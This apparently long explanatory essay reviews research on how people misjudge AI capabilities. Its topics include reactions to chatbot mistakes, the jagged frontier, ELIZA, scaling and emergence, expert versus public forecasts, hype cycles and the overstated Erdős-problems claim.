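
Unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's quality by 80% more than reasonable ones did. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to some articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Afterwards, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and six people, so the choice of link is better evidence.

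All the mistakes came from the same chatbot, and parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. The people who saw the baby-food type of mistake were therefore wrong to think the system was worse. But they had seen only mistakes, chosen by the experimenters, and had little other evidence.

Raux suggests that developers could penalise the mistakes that most damage trust when they train a chatbot. This would make people's expectations of the chatbot more accurate if it also made its pattern of errors more human. If it only made the errors look more reasonable, users might find them harder to notice.

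### Nineteen thousand judgments

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers 79 tasks, from law and chemistry to puzzles designed to be hard for LLMs. It defines the *human generalization function* as how a person, after seeing an AI system's answer to one question, revises their belief about whether it will get another right.

A simple example shows why this expectation matters. Suppose two systems can answer every arithmetic question. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second system can do everything the first can and more, but someone who sees it do arithmetic and multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, it will get a third of them wrong. The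 first system will get none wrong, because they will use it only for arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a language model to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgments in total.

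The researchers then tested whether a computer could predict when people would change their minds. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a pair of questions that changed someone's beliefs above a pair that didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the LLM had got the first question right scored 0.60. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the researchers trained on the survey answers, scored 0.81, while GPT-4, given ten examples, scored only 0.64. BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after the LLM gives a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after it gives a right one (32%).

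BERT's score of 0.81 would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, which would be harder to tell apart. The 492 test pairs came from the 1% that an earlier version of the predictor rated most likely to change beliefs and the 1% it rated least likely. People seem to generalise in consistent ways, but it is less clear how consistent they are across everyday questions.

### Why GPT-4 came both first and last

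The study's best-known result is that, of eight LLMs, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes had minor consequences and worst when they had serious ones. For this result, the study used BERT to estimate people's beliefs and did not observe people deciding when to use GPT-4.

The score works as follows. Let *p* be the share of questions an LLM gets right, and let *b* be people's confidence that it will get a particular question right. The score is

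[*p* × (average *b* on right answers) + α(1 − *p*) × (average of 1 − *b* on wrong answers)] / [*p* + α(1 − *p*)].

α sets how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. It is 1 for someone who uses the LLM only when they are at least 50% confident, and 99 for someone who requires 99% confidence. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.569 and the weakest model, Alpaca, scored 0.466. At 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

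Much of this would happen even if people couldn't tell one question from another. Suppose they are 60% confident that each answer from any LLM is right. At the 50% threshold, an LLM that gets 80% of questions right would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and one that gets 40% right would score 0.48. The better LLM scores higher because it is right more often and people lean towards expecting right answers. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so both would score about 0.4.

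GPT-4 comes last partly because people are slightly more confident about the questions it gets wrong than about those that weaker LLMs get wrong, presumably because they have seen it answer other questions correctly. But the difference is only a percentage point or two, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the published scores have no margins of error. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves an LLM's score at 99%. A cautious user would care a great deal about those mistakes, so the result doesn't show that such a user would be better off with Alpaca.

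The individual cases are more convincing. Llama-2, whose largest version was in the study, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed an almost identical puzzle. Seeing the first answer had made survey respondents more confident that it would solve the second, as it would nearly anyone.

### The jagged frontier

People also seem to expect AI's skills to be more even than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. On average, participants who got no feedback expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points and AI to beat them by 3.0. They also expected AI's scores to vary less from one subject to another.

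Other participants saw the real scores after every set. They adjusted quickly at first, but after 16 sets they still rated the better AI systems about 0.6 points above the better human players, although the experimenters had matched the two for accuracy. Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2023 with AI systems that are now very old, so the results are better evidence about people's assumptions than about AI. Trivia also fits the popular image of a computer that has memorised everything, and people might expect less of AI at other tasks, such as giving advice.

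People who expect an AI system to be evenly skilled can do worse work when they use it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4, and in 2023 coined the term *jagged technological frontier* for the boundary between tasks that an AI system does well and tasks that it does badly. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that look equally difficult can fall on opposite sides. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) says the trial showed that access to GPT-4 could make consultants do worse on tasks that the system does badly. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the harm to consultants misjudging whether a task was within the system's abilities.

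The consultants were highly trained people doing the type of work they do every day, so expertise in a job doesn't tell someone which tasks AI can do well. That boundary has also moved a long way since GPT-4, and what a consultant learned about it in 2023 would now be out of date. Calling AI's abilities "jagged" treats the order in which humans find tasks difficult as the standard. If tasks were ranked by how easy they are for a computer, human skill would look just as jagged.

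In theory, misjudging what AI can do can cancel out the benefits of AI progress. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) mathematically models a worker with limited time, who can take more care over each project or take on more projects. If the worker overestimates the AI, they put too little care into each project, and over some range a more capable AI system leads to less successful work in total. If the worker underestimates it, better AI still helps, but more slowly. The model has no experimental data behind it, but it shows how performance at work could fall as AI capability rises, even if both are measured correctly.

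### When a failure hides an ability

The machine mistakes discussed so far were real shortcomings that people gave too much or too little weight. Firestone argues that some mistakes are not shortcomings of the kind they appear to be. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does. Brooks uses the same terms to warn that a machine may succeed at a task with little underlying competence. Firestone is concerned with the opposite case, in which a machine may fail despite having considerable competence.

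Babies seem to know that things fall. When researchers show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Firestone finds similar cases in computer vision. Some image classifiers, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently labelled a pattern of meaningless stripes as a crossword puzzle. That looks absurd, but the list didn't include "stripes that look a bit like a crossword". People given the same restriction tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. In another experiment, researchers altered a picture of a cat until classifiers that received it through a simulated human eye mistook it for a dog. The altered picture looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

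*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) extends the argument to LLMs. One study found that people were better than LLMs at grammar in complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the LLMs had not. When another researcher gave LLMs a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can reason by analogy. LLMs did well at analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that LLMs can't reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which LLMs do badly without tools, so the worse results could reflect poor counting.

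An LLM's performance also depends on how much computation it can use. An LLM that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed if it can write out intermediate steps first. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to giving a student pen and paper. This type of failure may be the most important one for forecasting AI, because it can disappear without developers building a new system. Someone who took a wrong instant answer as proof that LLMs couldn't do a kind of problem would have been surprised by the results once LLMs could write out their steps.

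A determined enthusiast can use this line of argument to excuse any failure. To guard against this, Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, so the failure looked real. Firestone also considered the image classifiers' inability to judge whether two shapes were the same a real failure, because it persisted in conditions that seemed fair.

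Critics can also judge machines against an inflated picture of what people can do, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, following Buckner, calls *anthropofabulation*. Adults got a third of Dreyfuss and Raux's school mathematics problems wrong. Anyone who takes each of ChatGPT's errors as proof that it doesn't understand mathematics should conclude the same about those adults.

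When a chatbot recommends baby food instead of a car seat, its hidden ability is useless to the user until somebody finds a way to bring it out. That ability matters more for predicting what the next version will do.

### Whether the effect persists with newer models

ChatGPT 3.5 and the original GPT-4 are long out of date, and so are their particular mistakes. Whether people still misjudge AI in this way depends on whether they still assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and whether that assumption is still unreliable.

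The most recent evidence comes from the April 2026 version of a study by He and colleagues, who asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that they projected their own choices onto it much less.

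These findings are about people projecting their tastes onto AI, and people might find it easier to learn what AI is good at than what it would choose. Participants also projected their own choices onto other people to about the same extent, but their predictions about people were much better. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that the problem will go away once everyone has used a chatbot.

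How well human difficulty predicts AI difficulty depends on which tasks are compared. Dreyfuss and Raux, writing in early 2025, cite tests in which newer AI agents still found some tasks hard that are simple for people, and some simple that are hard for people. But METR can measure time horizons only because AI systems succeed less often at software tasks that take people longer, so human difficulty is a useful guide across a wide range of software tasks. It is a poorer guide when comparing individual tasks of similar length, or tasks from different fields, such as software and tasks that depend on vision.

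So projection probably still misleads people, though how much depends on the subject. One source of error will shrink as AI systems stop failing at things people find easy, but we can't tell from experiments with ChatGPT 3.5 how far that has gone.

### From skills to dates

None of these experiments asked people *when* AI would be able to do something, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of pace. Dreyfuss and Raux come closest with another model, in which a technology improves over time. In this model, people who project human patterns of skill onto the technology adopt it later than they should, then use it for too much, including tasks that people still do better. This reverses the order in Amara's law, but the model describes how people use a technology rather than what they predict about it.

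If people project human patterns of skill onto machines, they should also expect AI to master tasks that people find easy too early and hard ones too late. Two of the clearest forecasting errors fit this pattern. Most adults can learn to drive, and car executives expected self-driving cars too early. Hardly anyone can win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, and superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to win one by 2025. But Herbert Simon expected a computer chess champion much too soon, even though chess is also hard for people.

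A handful of famous cases can't show whether projection distorts forecasts. Researchers could test this better by taking a long list of tasks with forecast dates, such as the 39 in the AI Impacts survey, and asking a separate group of people how hard each one is for a person. If projection does distort forecasts, the tasks rated hardest should be the ones that AI masters earliest relative to their predicted dates.

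## Does knowing how AI systems work improve judgment?

People who judge an AI system by its behaviour often go wrong because they assume that skills that go together in people also go together in the system. There is little evidence that learning how the system works helps. In a 2017 experiment that measured accuracy directly, people's predictions improved with practice, but giving them explanations produced no detectable further improvement.

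### Newton's iPhone

In MIT Technology Review, Brooks illustrates what he calls "imagining magic" with a story in which someone brings Isaac Newton to the present and hands him an iPhone. The phone plays films, shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia* and does arithmetic very quickly. Newton understood light better than almost anyone of his time, but he couldn't work out from his science what the phone *can't* do. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. He might also suppose that it would work forever, as a prism does, because he knew nothing about electricity and so wouldn't expect the battery to run out.

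Both guesses overestimate the phone, which fits Brooks's argument that people expect too much. But Newton would also be unlikely to guess that the phone could find its position using satellites. Someone who doesn't know a machine's limits may believe it can do impossible things and also fail to foresee what it can actually do.

### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote a program that held typed conversations. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply (Weizenbaum 1966, *ELIZA*). A rule for "I am" could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it treated any other words after "I am" the same way.

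Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so they supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months when she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his two accounts of the incident, from 1967 and 1976. In the second, he concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Later writers used the term *Eliza effect* for the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words.

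One request for privacy is weak evidence for that conclusion. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and Weizenbaum says the secretary knew she was talking to a machine. Retellings often confuse her with the "young lady" whose conversation with ELIZA he published. Eliza Archaeology found several versions of that conversation, and evidence that someone had tidied it up for publication.

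Weizenbaum wrote that once a program's workings are explained plainly, its "magic crumbles away" and people think they could have written it themselves. With ELIZA, the explanation also improves predictions. One of his sample rules needs exactly one word between "you" and "me", so anyone who knows the rule can tell that it won't match "It seems you love and hate me". But with more complicated systems, people can lose respect for a program without getting better at predicting what it will do.

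### How much people think they understand

Many people think they could explain how things work in more detail than they really can, a belief called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

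People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as capital cities, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found this overconfidence in experts as well as novices.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily believe they know how it produces its answers. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may strengthen this illusion of understanding, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

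These experiments show that people overrate their knowledge, but not that more knowledge would improve their predictions. Most people can predict what a zipper will do even if they can't explain how it works.

### Who is keenest to use AI?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents guessed that people who knew more would want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

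The studies mostly found the opposite. In the five studies below, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about AI. The last column, calculated from the published statistics, gives the share of the variation in willingness that test scores could explain.

| Participants | What the study measured | Change per extra correct answer | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | 5% |
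| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human, five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human, 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | 4% |

Another study points in the same direction, but the link is weak. It compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI in countries with more AI expertise. Its measure of expertise counted things like AI job titles and programming activity, which reflect a country's technology industry more than its ordinary citizens' knowledge. The estimated effect also shrank by about 40% after accounting for differences in income, education and life expectancy.

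Tully and colleagues attribute the link to people seeing AI as magical. People with lower scores agreed more with statements likening AI to wizardry, for example, and reported more awe. In the American sample, though, this accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link.

The effect of knowing more also depended on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people considered either jobs that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, or related jobs that don't, such as checking an outlet's sources. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points on the first kind of job and raised it by 0.08 on the second. People who knew more seem to have been choosier about where to use AI rather than simply less keen on it.

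Careless answers might explain some of this. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and land near the middle of the preference scale. If careful people mostly want a human to do a job, the random clickers will look unusually keen on AI. The surveys included attention checks, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a few careless people can produce a weak correlation.

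The result most relevant to the pace of AI concerns how capable people think AI is, rather than how willing they are to use it. The researchers asked the 1,000 online participants how capable AI was at seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. Those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising AI as magical may lead consumers to overestimate it. That may be true, but the people most inclined to see AI as magical expected less of it on average.

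These studies don't show who was right, because a rating of AI's capability from 1 to 7 has no correct answer and nobody compared the ratings with what AI systems could do. The researchers also measured people's knowledge without trying to change it, so the studies can't show how a course on AI would affect their expectations.

### Practice and explanations

A better test of people's judgment is to have them predict what a system will do and then score their predictions. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) did this with a program that answered questions about photographs and was right about 62% of the time. People with no preparation expected it to be right 75% of the time. They often expected it to answer counting questions correctly, although it couldn't really count and tended to answer "2".

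In the main experiment, each participant saw one question, such as what colour an umbrella was, paired with 100 photographs. Some participants predicted whether the program would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photographs, some participants learned after each guess what the program had done. The scores in this table come from the last 50, when nobody got feedback.

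| Preparation | Right or wrong? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| 50 photographs with feedback | 76% | 51% |
| Same best guess every time, for comparison | 58% | 31% |

Other participants got the feedback and some information about how the program worked, either its confidence in its top five answers or a map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced it. They did not do significantly better than people who got feedback alone. The program's output did contain useful information, since a small neural network trained on it could predict the program's successes and failures with 81% accuracy. But people couldn't extract that information from the charts, and when the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns that weren't there.

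Each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the explanations. The setting also made it easy to learn from practice, because participants trained on the same question they would face in the test and the program had only 1,000 possible answers. Fifty examples aren't enough to learn how a modern chatbot behaves, since it can answer almost any question in almost any words.

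The researchers also tried a short version on two experts, without feedback. A specialist in this type of program scored 80%, and a computer-vision researcher in another specialty scored 60%. Even if that difference is real, Chandrasekaran and colleagues couldn't tell how much of it came from the specialist's knowledge of how the programs worked and how much came from having seen many of their mistakes.

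### What researchers can predict

Researchers who build LLMs can predict a new model's *loss* quite well before they train it. During training, an LLM gives a probability to every word that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that did come next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

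Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve such as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β come from the fit. They can then extend the curve to a much larger model.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and subjects like arithmetic are a tiny part of what people write. A small drop in the loss could come from slightly better spelling or from learning to add. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues pointed to this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion adjustable values succeeded less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion succeeded 8% of the time, and the full model, with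 175 billion, succeeded 80% of the time.

The same year, Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that researchers could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the models. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite this argument as a reason for more rigorous testing.

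Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If only a fully correct answer counts, the model's expected score is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy on each step of a multi-step problem has made a lot of progress, but its score on whole problems hardly moves. A later improvement from 90% to 99% looks like a breakthrough. On a test of 200 such problems, the 50% model would most likely get none right, and a forecaster who saw only that zero couldn't tell whether the ability was close or far off.

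If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jumps are less mysterious, but forecasters still have to predict them because people who use AI want completely correct answers. Their argument suggests that forecasters could partly solve this problem by giving credit for each correct step and extrapolating those scores. This works only when someone knows what the steps are, and nobody knows them for a task like writing a persuasive legal brief.

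More recent work suggests that the problem remains. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published attempts to predict task results from a model's loss and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases. Averages over many tasks are steadier, so a forecaster can be roughly right about the overall trend without knowing which task AI will master next.

### "It only predicts the next word"

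ELIZA's rules are simple enough to follow with pencil and paper, but an LLM's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can follow by hand. People therefore rely on a summary, most commonly that an LLM only predicts the next word. This is a fair enough description of how an LLM produces text, though developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers.

Knowing that an LLM predicts the next word is almost no help in working out which tasks it will fail. To predict what comes after "17 times 23 is", a system must either have memorised the answer or have some way of multiplying. The small versions of GPT-3 couldn't add three-digit numbers and the largest usually could, though all of them worked by predicting the next word. Someone who expected them to fail for that reason would have been right about the small versions and wrong about the largest. Joseph Weizenbaum observed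 that a program's magic crumbles once its workings are explained. The risk is that people treat the machine seeming less impressive as evidence about what it can do.

Looking inside a model can also make people expect too much. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark showed that a simple formula could recover the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of LLMs, including Llama-2. Their paper went viral as proof that LLMs had learned maps of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues then fed coordinates mixed with random noise and a lot of irrelevant data into a small, untrained neural network. A similar formula recovered a rough world map from that network too. They argue that finding meaningful patterns inside a model is therefore no evidence of general intelligence.

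They are right about general intelligence, since even a perfect map inside a model wouldn't show that the model could plan a train journey. But the comparison somewhat understates what Llama-2 had learned. The untrained network received the coordinates as input, though in garbled form, whereas Llama-2 received only the names of places, so any information it had about their locations must have come from its training.

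### Experts and the public

Experts and the public give different forecasts of AI progress, as they would if knowing about AI changed what people expect. The LEAP panel's first three surveys, in 2025, included 1,400 members of the American public as well as experts. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the comparisons and more on 21%.

| Forecast for 2030 | Experts | Public |
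|---|---|---|
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 20% | 12% |
| Share predicting that AI will have mastered FrontierMath | 23% | 6% |

The first two rows give the median forecasts. The two groups' forecasts overlap a good deal, and the experts disagree widely. The most optimistic quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI would make up at least 50% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter predicted 10% or less.

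In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of US adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. However, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Many people seem to expect less benefit and more harm from AI than the experts do. Whether they call its effect positive also depends on their values as well as their predictions. Experts may also think well of AI because they chose to work on it.

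Differences in expectation don't show which group is more accurate, and few of the forecasts can be checked yet. Pew's questions are about the next 20 years, and most of LEAP's are about 2030 or 2040. An early hint comes from the FrontierMath benchmark. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on its hardest tier in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If the forecast question on FrontierMath resolves the same way, most people in both groups will have been too pessimistic, though the experts somewhat less so. But that is only one question, and it would be settled this early only because progress was fast.

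The LEAP panel includes 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, as well as people from industry and policy. Comparing every pair of these groups on each relevant question produced 32 statistically significant differences in 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists presumably know much more than economists about how an LLM works, yet as groups they expect much the same future. Experts within each group disagree so much that the surveys could have missed modest differences between groups. Nobody will know whether the computer scientists' forecasts are more accurate until the outcomes of more questions are known.

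## Who exaggerates AI progress, and does it change what people believe?

Most people form opinions about AI without testing it or studying how it works. They rely on companies, researchers and journalists, who often gain from sounding certain. It is easy to find claims about AI that were false when made, but much harder to show that they changed what the public expects.

### What strong claims are worth

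A company that promises fast progress finds it easier to raise money, recruit staff and win customers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's development work its model Claude was doing, and warned that AI might eventually build its own successors. As Nolan (2026) pointed out, Anthropic was then valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. The same document argued that the world should have the option to pause AI development. That argument seems unlikely to attract investors, although warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its capabilities.

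Other people benefit from exaggeration too. Investors who already own a stake in an AI company gain when new investors believe its promises. Researchers compete for grants and jobs, and a breakthrough helps them win both. Journalists can get "AI solves famous problem" published more easily than "AI slightly better at searching old papers".

People can also benefit from dismissing AI. When an OpenAI executive made a false claim about mathematics in October 2025, the people who taunted him included Yann LeCun of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). Both worked for competitors. Commentators can build a reputation by seeing through hype, and a dismissal that gives no date is hard to prove wrong.

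A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false, and companies also have some reason to be careful. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that Anthropic has an incentive to hype AI progress, but that its plan for reducing catastrophic risks depends on people trusting what it says about its models. Redwood puts more trust in the specific figures Anthropic publishes in formal documents than in its chief executive's offhand remarks.

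### Promises that help to make themselves true

*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the *sociology of expectations*, a branch of social science that studies how people in science and technology produce and spread expectations outside formal forecasting. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures depend on promises for momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investors must keep funding it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a journal issue on the idea that expectations help shape the future as well as describe it.

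Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Once sponsors find the promise credible enough to fund, the researchers who took the money have to deliver, and their rivals fear falling behind. Moore's law is the standard example. It began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chip makers later planned their investments around a version of it, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up.

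Something similar has happened with large AI models. In a March 2025 talk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold a year, while companies' spending was rising about tenfold (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Together, these rough figures imply that the resources behind the best models were growing about 40-fold a year. Much of that money came from people who believed that bigger models would be better, and it helped fund the models that provided evidence for that belief.

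But a promise can only be self-fulfilling if money can produce what was promised. Hyperloop attracted investors too, and it still didn't deliver. More money buys more chips, which have so far led to higher test scores, but it is harder to get hospitals to change their routines by spending more. Promises about AI's capabilities may therefore be more self-fulfilling than promises about its economic effects. That would fit the record since 2021, but it is hard to prove because the sociologists rely mostly on case studies, which can't show what would have happened without the promise.

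### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of inflated expectations is the *hype cycle*, which Gartner, a research and advisory company, has published versions of since 1995. According to ACT Wiki's *Gartner Hype Cycle*, a technology starts with an "innovation trigger", rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", climbs a "slope of enlightenment" and reaches a "plateau of productivity", when it becomes mainstream. This is close to Amara's law drawn as a curve. Gartner says the method shows how a technology will evolve over time.

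David Gerard, a writer critical of cryptocurrencies, objects that no empirical studies support the curve and that it leaves out technologies that don't follow it. He adds that the curve appeals to supporters of failed technologies because it presents success as inevitable.

The available tests mostly support him. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed more than 200 emerging technologies from Gartner's annual charts and found that only a handful had moved through the phases roughly as the curve predicts. More than 50 appeared on the charts for only one year. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

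These counts depend on where Gartner placed each technology, and a technology that disappeared from the charts may have only changed its name. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) avoided these problems in *Comparing technological hype cycles* by studying internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors directly. They found that the patterns of hype varied a lot, so even this small sample shows that technologies don't all follow a single curve.

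Gartner placed generative AI in the trough of its hype cycle in 2025, the same year that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the trough is supposed to describe expectations rather than sales, but someone who used the chart to predict adoption would have been badly misled.

People can exaggerate hype cycles too. Nik Brown writes that biotechnology researchers seem to go back and forth constantly between hype and disappointment, then admits that this description may be exaggerated.

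### Words that mislead the people who use them

Some exaggeration is sincere. Researchers can mislead themselves when they use "suitcase words" for their own programs. Brooks took the term from Marvin Minsky, whose examples included "consciousness".

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott described how names can exaggerate what programs do. A *wishful mnemonic* is a name that describes what a programmer hopes code will do. A programmer who calls the main part of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell, Simon and a colleague, had caused needless excitement. He suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network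 Searcher" instead.

*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (Melanie Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. One is the use of wishful mnemonics, which are names that suggest a program has a human ability or that a test measures one. Mitchell's examples include a benchmark called General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs beat the average human score on tests like this, headlines announced that machines understood language better than people, but the results showed only that the programs did better on those tests.

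Loaded names can also make people expect too little, as "autocomplete" does for LLMs, and McDermott's renaming test is just as useful for those names. It helps to replace an impressive or dismissive word with a description of what the system did.

### How ten references became ten solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand unsolved problems. Mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, as The Decoder explains, so somebody may have published one he hasn't seen.

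In October 2025, a small success turned into a false claim in three steps:

1. A mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more, according to Scientific American.
2. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.
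3. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

"Found" can mean "worked out" or "located in the existing literature", and most readers assumed the first. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025), and Weil deleted it.

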